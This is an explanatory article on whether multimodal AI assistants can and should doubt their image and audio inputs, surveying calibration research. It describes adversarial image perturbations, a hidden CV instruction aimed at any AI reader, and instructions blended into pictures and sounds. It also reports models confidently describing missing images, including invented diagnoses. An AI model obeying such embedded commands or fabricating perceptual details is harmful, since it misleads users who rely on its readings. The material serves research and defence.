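# Should AI assistants express calibrated suspicion toward their own perceptual inputs?

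## What does it mean for an assistant to doubt what it sees or hears?

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, which has learned to continue text. Many assistants also accept photographs, screenshots, video and speech, and people rely on them to read letters, check receipts or transcribe meetings. Some assistants also act on what they take in, for example by clicking a button shown in a screenshot. These images, videos and sounds are called perceptual inputs, as opposed to typed text. A perceptual input can be bad because it is too blurred to read, because someone doctored it to make the model err, or because it faithfully records something that was staged or generated.

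An assistant's doubt consists of a score or statement that an answer may be wrong or an input unsound, and behaviour that changes accordingly. It has little to do with inner experience. Such doubt is useful only if it is stronger when a problem is more likely. An assistant that attached a warning to every photograph would help its user no more than one that never warned. The questions are then which doubts an assistant can have accurately and which of them it should voice.

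### How a picture or a recording becomes numbers

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. An audio-language model takes sound and text and produces text or speech. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, reduces how they work to three steps: they encode the raw signal as lists of numbers, reason over those lists, and decode the result into an answer.

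*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an openly released Google model, processes images. A photograph enters as a square of 896 by 896 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, or about 2.4 million numbers in all. A vision encoder, a separate neural network trained beforehand on images, cuts the square into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each patch. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 lists to 256. A final multiplication gives each list the length that the language model uses for a fragment of a word. The 256 lists, called visual tokens, then join the user's typed question in one sequence.

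Sound is processed in a similar way. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes a system in which thirty seconds of audio start as 480,000 measurements of the sound wave. Software converts them into a spectrogram, a table showing how much energy each of 128 frequency bands holds, with a new column every hundredth of a second. An encoder condenses the 3,000 columns into 750 lists of numbers, about 25 per second. Google's commercial Gemini models work on a comparable scale, using 258 tokens for a small image and 32 for a second of audio, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

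The word "token" is a little misleading because, as *Sema* (2026) points out, only text arrives as items from a fixed vocabulary, while images and sound usually arrive as continuous values. An attacker can only replace a typed word with another word, but can change every pixel in an image slightly and all at once.

Some newer models have no separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a version that feeds patches of raw pixels and 40-millisecond slices of raw sound almost directly into the language model. The early layers of this model learned to do an encoder's job, processing a picture or recording in largely the same way whatever question or other input comes with it. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave the model 1,000 speech recordings and varied the accompanying text and picture. Through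 the first 12 of its 48 layers, the numbers representing the speech hardly changed. Photographs with matching, mismatched or missing captions gave the same pattern.

This matters for doubt because the part of the system that composes the answer works from a summary. If the averaging erased the last digit of a serial number, the later layers cannot recover it. They will still produce a next word, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks from among them. Internal confidence is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in the answer, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "80%".

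### Why there is no second look

A person who cannot read a label can tilt the bottle, but a model has only the pixels it was given. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, writes for Google that leading models typically process the world in "a single, static glance" and have to guess at any fine detail they miss. Google's remedy lets the model write and run code that crops and enlarges parts of the image, then feeds the enlargement back in. Google reports that this improved results by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. Enlarging can recover detail lost when the image was shrunk, but not detail the camera never captured, so *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (2025) distinguishes zooming within a picture from moving the viewpoint to get a new one.

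Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested what moving the viewpoint adds. They put a camera on a robot arm and let a vision-language model look again from another position, ask the user, or commit to an object. The nine tabletop scenes involved things like medicine boxes with the relevant text turned away or too small to read. When the model had to choose from its first view alone, without asking anything, it reliably identified the right object in two scenes. With the moving camera and the option to ask, it succeeded in all nine. The trial was tiny, but it illustrates the difference between missing information that an assistant can get by looking again and information that only the user can supply, such as which of two medicines they want.

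Most assistants have no robot arm to tilt a bottle and check its label, so they have to ask the user for more evidence, such as another photo of the label in better light.

### Four ways an input can mislead

Suppose someone photographs a medicine label in a dim bedroom and asks for the dose, but the dose is a grey smear in the photo. This input is degraded, meaning that blur, darkness or noise has made it hard to read, with no harm intended. The appropriate doubt is "I cannot read this." It has stronger evidence than any other doubt an assistant might have, because the smear is visible in the picture. How much models actually lower their confidence on such pictures has to be measured.

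Suppose a seller alters the photograph of a scratched phone so that a shopping assistant describes it as new, while a buyer still sees the scratches. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a model err and barely noticeable to people. Here the assistant should doubt its own reading of the photograph, which may have been altered. This is a strange doubt to ask for, since that reading is all the model has. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) explains that an encoder fooled by such a change passes its error on to everything downstream. The language model then reasons correctly from false premises.

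In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) got a small open model to describe a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance. They attacked four such models with full access to each one's vision encoder, and changed no pixel value by more than 5% of its range. In at least 93% of cases, the description no longer matched the original picture. Steering a model towards a particular false description was much harder, with success rates between 2% and 41%. The models had roughly two to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and another language model judged the descriptions. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do to a commercial assistant whose encoder is secret.

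Suppose a recruiter gives an assistant a scanned CV with a command in pale text in the margin for any AI reading the page to rank this applicant first. This is an embedded instruction, a command that someone other than the user has placed inside an image or recording for the model to obey. The model may read every word correctly and still mistake the command for one from its user, so it needs to doubt the command's authority. More accurate perception would not prevent this mistake and might even make it more likely.

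Finally, suppose a father receives a voice message in which his daughter urgently asks for money, and he asks an assistant to summarise it and prepare the transfer. The voice is a clone, but the message contains no hidden command or other trick aimed at the model. The input is fabricated, meaning that the model reads it correctly but it shows something that did not happen. Doubt about whether the daughter made the request is doubt about the world outside the recording. The best evidence may also lie outside the recording, and the father could look for it by ringing his daughter.

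A real input can fall into more than one of these categories. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh et al., 2023) describes using perturbations to blend instructions into pictures and sounds, so that one file carried both a computed alteration and a command. The models could still talk sensibly about the picture while following the instruction. A forger can also combine categories by blurring a fake to hide its flaws.

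Still, a single all-purpose "suspicion score" would be a poor idea. A sharper photograph would resolve the doubt about the medicine label but wouldn't help with the cloned voice. A low-confidence flag that works well on smeared text may not trigger in the other three cases, because the model can assign high confidence to its reading of the input in all of them.

### Where adversarial examples came from

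The term dates from a December 2013 paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which studied image classifiers, networks that assign one label to a picture. The researchers changed correctly labelled photographs so slightly that the two versions were hard to tell apart, yet the network labelled every altered one "ostrich". Other networks trained on different pictures also mislabelled many of the altered images.

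A perturbed input is very different from one degraded by ordinary noise. In one experiment, researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed to mislead the classifier brought its accuracy to zero, though they were only about one sixteenth as strong as the noise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and each input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. With ε at 0.01 and m at 0.1, a hundred inputs move the score by only 0.1, but a million move it by 1,000, and images have a great many inputs. Random noise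 raises the sum about as often as it lowers it, so its effects largely cancel out, which is why the noisy digits were still recognized so well. Neural networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave similarly enough for the explanation to apply.

In the same paper, a digit-reading network mislabelled 89.4% of altered images that people could still read easily, and its average confidence in those wrong labels was 97.6%. Training on altered images cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so its confidence was not a much better guide to when it was wrong.

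*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacks against learning systems to 2004 and work on evading spam filters, and dates fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material even earlier. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside pictures, where filters that read text would miss them.

The problem reached assistants in 2023, when Carlini, Nasr and colleagues published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They found that the text-based attacks of the day mostly failed against a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output, but that altered images could make comparable picture-reading models produce it. Bagdasaryan and his co-authors extended the attacks to sound, and in their scenario the user was now the victim, an ordinary person asking about a picture from a website or an email. They first tried writing the command in the picture as text, but this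 failed on the two open models they used. They noted that it might work on models trained to read text in images, and assistants now routinely read such text.

Research since then has focused mostly on images and video. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the original puzzle of small perturbations a "toy" problem by the standards of today's assistants and consider it largely unsolved after a decade of work.

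### Measuring whether a doubt is any good

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is 5 points, or 0.05.

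A low calibration error can hide a useless confidence score. Imagine a model that reads 100 labels, gets 90 right, and says "90% sure" every single time. Its calibration is perfect. But a user who wants to know which ten labels to check again learns nothing. What is missing is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the usual measure of it is AUROC: the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the score is confidence, the positive cases are the right answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

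AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and C⁻ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie earns half a point. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones there are 900 possible pairs, and for the model that always says 90% every pair is a tie. That makes 450 points out of 900, or 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect ranking scores 1.0.

Three imaginary models, each of which gets 90 of 100 labels right, show how far the two measures can diverge:

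| What the model says | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on 80 labels (76 right), 70% on the other 20 (14 right) | 0 | 0.72 |
| 60% on every right answer, 50% on every wrong one | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The model in the bottom row is badly calibrated, but it would be the most useful of the three once users knew that its "60%" means "certainly right". *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) also uses the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and discrimination. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

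The top row has real counterparts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports on small classifiers meant to flag questions where a language model's stored facts conflict over time. Their calibration error was very low, below 0.02, but their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Because such conflicts were rare, a classifier could achieve low calibration error by giving nearly every question the same low probability, even if it couldn't tell which questions involved conflicts.

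AUROC can grade suspicion as well as confidence. The score is then the assistant's estimate that an image has been tampered with, the tampered images are the positive cases, and the formula stays the same. However, AUROC and calibration both depend on the inputs used to measure them, which is a real weakness here. A model may be well calibrated on holiday photographs but very poorly calibrated on pictures that an attacker chose because the model gets them wrong.

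### What an assistant can do with a doubt

An assistant asked to read the smeared medicine label from earlier could answer "20 mg". It could hedge by saying "it looks like 20 mg, but the second digit is unclear". It could ask for a better photograph, or report what is wrong with this one and leave the decision to the user. If it was about to order a refill, it could ask for confirmation first. Or it could abstain from naming a dose.

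An assistant that withholds answers it doubts will also withhold some correct ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimate how many for factual questions in text. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value in the studies they reviewed. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28%. Yona et al. recommend hedging instead, provided each hedge reflects the model's uncertainty about that answer. For example, "I am confident" should mean that the model would likely give the same answer if asked again.

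That standard works for the smeared label, where repeated attempts might well give 20, 26 and 28. It works much less well for the tank, because a model whose encoder has been fooled would probably answer "ambulance" every time and meet the standard while being wrong. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving what models know. Against an attacker, the warning has to come from something other than the model's uncertainty about its answer, such as a separate check on the image or a second source.

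The CV raises another problem because the assistant may have no uncertainty to express. It can read the line in the margin and know that the recruiter did not write it. Ignoring the command protects the ranking, but the recruiter won't learn that an applicant tried to rig it unless the assistant reports the attempt.

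## Do models express less confidence when an image or recording is poor?

A model's reading of the smeared medicine label may well be wrong, but most models researchers have tested hardly lower their stated confidence as images get worse. Many will even describe an image when they haven't been given one. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words often predict its mistakes better than its stated confidence does, at least in open models, where outsiders can read those probabilities.

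### Ways to estimate uncertainty

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask in the prompt for a number from 0 to 100. This works even with commercial assistants that return only text. But the model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of the reply, and a model that has learned from mostly confident answers may write "90" whatever the picture shows.

Anyone who runs an open model can read its probabilities and average them. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, computes internal confidence as

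c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and each p is the probability the model gave to that token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The calculation costs almost nothing, but many commercial services keep the probabilities to themselves. An average can also bury the one token that matters. If a model gives six tokens of a sentence about the dose a probability of 0.99 each, and the deciding digit only 0.50, the average is still 0.92.

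Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) includes a version that samples ten answers and abstains if no answer has a majority. This takes ten times as much compute and requires a way to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

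A developer can also change the input between attempts, such as by cropping the photograph, brightening it or leaving it out. An answer that changes when the picture gets slightly brighter was probably unreliable. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to judge whether the image affected them. The comparison can mislead, since a model may correctly call a banana yellow with or without the image.

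Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one. Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They collect 99 photographs with known answers and record the probability the model gave each right answer. They choose the cut-off that 90 of the 99 right answers reach, say 0.15. For a new photograph, the system returns every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A sharp dose label might produce the set {20 mg}, and a smeared one {20 mg, 26 mg, 28 mg}.

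The 90% guarantee assumes that the new photograph is drawn from the same source as the other 99. Its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and at least 90 of those places are above the cut-off. The argument no longer holds if the 99 photographs were taken in daylight and the new one in a dim bedroom. Even when it does hold, the 90% is an average over all photographs, so the system could be right on 99% of the clear ones and a much smaller share of the dark ones.

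### Two small models and 100 photographs of food

Ferdous compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers from two open models of about two billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. Each model was tested on 100 photographs of food, with four dishes to choose from for each. Every photograph appeared clean and in 18 damaged versions, which covered six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking followed by enlarging) at three severities each. This gave 1,900 answers per model.

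Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Some of its results were:

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe shrinking and enlarging | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
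| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence has a high AUROC in every row but the last, though some of these figures rest on very few mistakes. With clean photographs the model got about one in a hundred wrong, so the 0.92 depends almost entirely on where a single mistake ranked. The next four rows are better evidence because they have seven to thirteen mistakes each, and in them the AUROC of internal confidence is higher by 0.22 to 0.45.

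In severe low light, with brightness cut to 15% and noise added, the model's accuracy fell slightly below the 0.25 expected from picking a dish at random. Its stated confidence still averaged 0.87. Its internal confidence fell by only 0.057, while its accuracy fell by 0.77. The AUROC was 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few photographs.

SmolVLM stated a usable confidence in only one of fifteen attempts, which used three different prompts. The AUROC of its internal confidence was above chance (0.5) in every condition, ranging from 0.54 to 0.96, but several values were too imprecise to mean much. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its AUROC was 0.54.

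Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction for confidence that is consistently too high or too low. It converts a confidence into odds, raises the odds to the power 1/T, and converts the result back, with T chosen to give the best match on a calibration set. Qwen2-VL was underconfident on clean photographs, where it was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was about 90%. The best T was 0.5, which squares the odds, so a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 98.8% (odds of 81 to 1). The calibration error on clean photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

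In severe low light, the same rule raised a stated confidence of 87% to about 98%, although only 22% of the answers were right, and the calibration error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The correction depends only on stated confidence, which was nearly the same in good light and low light, so no value of T could have raised it in good light and lowered it in low light.

The study is small. It used one set of photographs, about 100 per condition, and the damage was artificial. The confidence prompt was chosen after a pilot on five pictures, and the multiple-choice format gave the models no way to decline to answer.

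The sharp drop in accuracy in low light may be partly an artefact. In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), the same Qwen2-VL model got 60% right in severe low light, compared with 22% earlier. Ferdous does not explain the difference. The follow-up's scoring accepts an answer such as "Beignets" even if the model ignores the requested format, so some of the earlier errors may have been formatting errors. Even 60% is far below the model's high accuracy in good light.

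### Does a larger model know better?

The follow-up compared versions of Qwen2-VL with two and seven billion parameters, both compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Averaged over the 19 conditions, the AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.80 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. Compression accounts for part of the smaller model's weakness, because its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.95 without it.

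In severe low light, the larger model got 80% right, and its internal confidence still had an AUROC of 0.89. Its stated confidence was little better than chance at every level of darkness, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.56. Both signals failed in the first study, but only stated confidence failed in the larger model. Even so, Ferdous recommends a separate check on image quality wherever severe darkness is likely.

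Ferdous then set a cut-off that let each model answer 90% of the clean photographs, and tested the same cut-off on degraded ones. In severe low light, the larger model answered 39% of the photographs and got all of those right. Under severe glare, the compressed smaller model answered 65% and got 18% of those wrong, so 12% of all the glare photographs received a wrong answer that passed the cut-off. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because it also sets its cut-off in advance on examples that may not resemble later inputs.

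### Commercial models

Outsiders usually have to judge commercial models by the confidence they state and whether they decline to answer. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all long since superseded, on photographs with noise, blur or JPEG compression added at five severities. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

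As damage to the images increased, the models' accuracy fell but their stated confidence barely changed. In one example, GPT-4 Vision spotted a tag on a sheep's ear and gave 95% confidence. With more noise in the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. The models did worst at counting. When asked for ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true number, they mostly gave ranges that contained it less than a quarter of the time.

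GPT-4 Vision declined to answer questions about blurred photographs much more often than the other two models, and it was also the best calibrated. Borszukovszki and colleagues conclude that refusing can improve calibration. Some of this improvement arises because they left refused questions out of the calculation, so a model that declined the hardest pictures was scored on easier ones. But a refusal also expresses doubt, which researchers will miss if they look only at confidence numbers. Refusals don't fully explain the differences in calibration, since the three models still differed on noisy versions of the easier questions, which they declined about equally often.

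More recent models can be much better calibrated, at least on undamaged images. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked ten models for their confidence on several sets of questions. On MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding across many academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.321. The error was 0.047 for o3, an OpenAI model trained to work with the image as it reasons. But this kind of training didn't guarantee good calibration. The smaller o4-mini has the same ability, yet its error on a set of visual mathematics problems was 0.327, compared with 0.111 for o3.

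Xuan and colleagues also posed the same problems as text and as pictures. Most models were worse calibrated on the pictures, so overconfidence about images is common. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, for example, had a calibration error of 0.431 on pictures and 0.200 on text. The exception among the larger models was o3, with 0.037 on pictures and 0.081 on text.

The 2026 evidence is also mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, found that larger models within a generation were better calibrated than smaller ones, but that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, was the worst calibrated of all. The better models were even underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know. Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident with video. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over four possible answers and found it about as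 certain when the options were video frames as when they were text, though its accuracy was low. Qwen2.5-72B also had low accuracy, but was less certain overall and much less certain about the visual options.

### Whether models decline when the evidence is missing

Two 2026 studies looked at whether models decline to answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues built a set of 2,079 questions and made about half of them unanswerable. They masked, blurred or darkened the relevant part of a picture, altered figures in documents, or rewrote the question so that it needed information missing from the picture.

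On the science questions in this set, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 declined 4.9%. Requiring a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer raised these figures to 26.6% and 39.0%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 3.0 and 5.5 percentage points. When the prompt also warned of consequences for wrong answers, Claude declined 56.7% of the unanswerable questions. Across the whole set, models declined more readily when evidence was absent than when it was contradictory or degraded, as with a smeared label. In those cases, they tried to interpret what was left.

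*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In some pairs, one video shows the outcome, such as where a ball ends up, and the other hides it behind a wall or stops before it happens. When a wall hid the outcome, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort declined to answer 6.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.0%. When the video stopped before the outcome, the rates were 1.3% and 6.5%.

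The models declined far more unanswerable cases when instructed to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Over the whole benchmark, which also includes questions with no possible answer, the rate rose from 10% to 57% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 83% for Gemini. They still seldom declined answerable cases by mistake, though those rates rose from 0.6% to 1.4% for GPT-5 and from 1.5% to 4.2% for Gemini. Evidently the models could recognise many of these gaps but did not act on them unprompted. Newer assistants may do better without the instruction.

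Pramono and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to separate answerable from unanswerable cases using the numbers in the internal layers of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When they tested the probe on cases of a different type, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. It did about as well on cases where the model had made up an answer. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test cases to choose the best layer.

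They also shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that the unanswerable cases had in common. When the prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know", this raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 11% to 54%. Without that permission, the share rose only from 0% to 1%. Like Ferdous's results, this suggests that the model contains useful information about uncertainty that often doesn't affect its answer. Two other open models gave similar probe results, but in one of them the shift worked just as well without permission.

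### Training models to state a better number

If the information is there, training might connect it to the stated confidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, tried this with deliberately damaged pictures. They took questions about an object, used other programs to outline that object, and added noise to it while leaving the background clear. A target confidence c determined the amount of noise:

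noise steps = maximum steps × (1 − c/100)

The target confidence, c, was 100% for an untouched object and 0% for the noisiest. The researchers trained four open models to state c, and then trained them further to prefer c over 100% − c.

After training on pictures in which the thing they were asked about was damaged, some models were better calibrated on one test of whether objects were present in a picture. Phi-3.5-vision's calibration error fell from 0.180 to 0.095 and Qwen-VL's from 0.570 to 0.423, but Qwen2-VL's barely changed, from 0.412 to 0.405. Training with noise spread over the whole picture brought no improvement, so the damage had to affect the thing in question.

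The targets in this method reflect how much noise the researchers added, not how often the model was right at that noise level. A model that can still recognise a steak in a very noisy image therefore learns to state low confidence anyway. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the models on standard benchmarks that test whether models invent objects and details, so it is unclear whether stated confidence would fall appropriately on a dark or blurred photograph.

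Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a model's calibration error can improve even if its stated confidence depends little on its reasoning. They studied a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that other researchers had trained to state separate confidences in its perception and its reasoning. The model writes a description of the picture before it answers. When they replaced this description with a different one, stated confidence hardly changed in 82–90% of comparisons, compared with about 40% for the original model before calibration training.

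This test is inconclusive because the model could still see the picture and might rightly have ignored a wrong description. But other results suggest the same thing. Hiding part of the model's written reasoning lowered its confidence slightly, while hiding all of it raised its confidence again. The trained model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" while reasoning in 57% of cases, but its confidence did not consistently drop afterwards. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low calibration error just by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, which is a subtler version of saying "90%" every time.

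### Pictures that nobody supplied

The most extreme case of missing evidence is having no image at all, as when an upload fails. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took questions about images in 20 fields, removed the images, and counted how often models described visual details without any sign of doubt, which they call a mirage. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all produced mirages, with an average rate above 60%. Adding instructions of the kind often used in model evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

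The invented details included car number plates and medical diagnoses. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common replies, but replies naming a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, together outnumbered them. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload might therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

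A model can be accurate and well calibrated on an image benchmark even if its confidence depends mostly on the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

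Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57–75% in 14 models. Their remedy uses a separate image encoder, rather than the model's own confidence, to decide whether to withhold an answer. The encoder measures how well the picture matches the question, and the system withholds the answer if the match is poor. This cut the mirage rate to 7.5%. This kind of check can catch a blank or wrong picture, but it may miss a smeared medicine label because the picture still matches a question about the label.

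### Sounds that were never played

Audio-language models make a similar mistake. For *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 6,500 questions about sounds that were absent from recordings. In some, they asked directly whether a sound was present. In others, they assumed it was, for example by asking how far away the seagulls were in a recording of waves with no seagulls. Another language model judged whether each answer accepted the false premise, and it agreed with human judges 92% of the time.

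Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted a false premise at these rates:

| Absent sound | Asked directly | Taken for granted | Taken for granted, after a voice in the recording mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the scene | 10.9% | 59.7% | 67.0% |
| Plausible in the scene | 22.0% | 71.1% | 79.7% |

The wording of the question mattered most. Gemini could detect that a sound was absent, since it often answered correctly when asked whether the sound was there, but it did not check when the question was worded as if it was. For the last column, the researchers added synthetic speech to the recordings, such as a voice saying it had just heard a dog. The open model Audio Flamingo 3 was even more easily misled. It accepted 15.6% of plausible absent sounds when asked directly and 89.0% when the question took them for granted. The added speech raised the second figure to 99.2% in the detailed results,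 though the paper's summary gives a peak of 95.35%.

Qwen2.5-Omni, another open model, was much more likely to give a wrong "yes" with high probability when asked about an absent sound that was plausible in the recording than when asked about an unrelated one. When the question assumed that an unrelated sound was present, telling the model to think step by step raised its error rate from 69% to 83%. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers cut that rate to 39%. Seth and colleagues did not ask for confidence numbers or vary the quality of the recordings, so their results do not show whether an assistant becomes less sure as a phone line gets noisier.

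### Does training reward confident guessing?

One explanation is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then a guess with even a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is better than declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. *Twin Worlds* (2026) cites work by Kalai and others for the view that developers train models mainly to maximise benchmark scores and not to recognise their limits. Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest a related cause, that people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound confident.

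Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a different explanation, which does not require anyone to reward guessing. In ordinary training, the penalty on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. They show that the best model that uses the image beats the best model that ignores it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

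Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty left when the image V is also given. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the picture can assign 0.9 to "yellow" and 0.1 to "green", for an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that reads the colour perfectly has a penalty of 0. If four colours were equally common, ignoring the picture would give an average penalty of 1.39. So when the answer is mostly predictable from the question, training does little to make a model use the image.

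The training data also contain hardly any blank or mismatched pictures, so the penalty does not determine how the model should respond to one. Ahmed and his co-authors propose that the model answers as if it had received the most likely picture for that question.

They tested the idea by giving Qwen2.5-VL 7B extra training on different mixtures of examples:

| Extra training examples | Unsupported answers to blank or wrong images | Good images wrongly declined |
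|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Good images only | 96.4% | 0% |
| Good images, with some unanswerable questions to decline | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Good and blank images | 61.1% | 0% |
| Good, blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The second row supports both explanations, since training on only answerable questions made the model answer almost everything. The third row favours the explanation from missing examples. That model learned to decline some questions, but it still answered most questions about blank and wrong images because its training hadn't paired bad images with refusals.

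The full mixture, combined with an earlier stage of training, reduced unsupported answers in all ten models that Ahmed and colleagues tried, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The judging program tended to overcount such answers, so the true rates are probably lower. As a side effect, models wrongly declined some good images, at a rate that varied unpredictably from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model. Models had the most trouble with bad images that were genuine and of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

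This training also seems to carry over to degraded images. As the researchers blurred good pictures, a model trained only on clear, blank and wrong ones went from declining to answer 22% of the time to 75%. How desirable that increase is depends on how many of the blurred pictures the model could still have read.

Some evidence counts against the idea that models have simply learned to guess. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower than when they let it assume that the image was there, so a mirage is not just a guess that the model fails to disclose. Unsupported answers also became less common with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, falling from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion without any special training.

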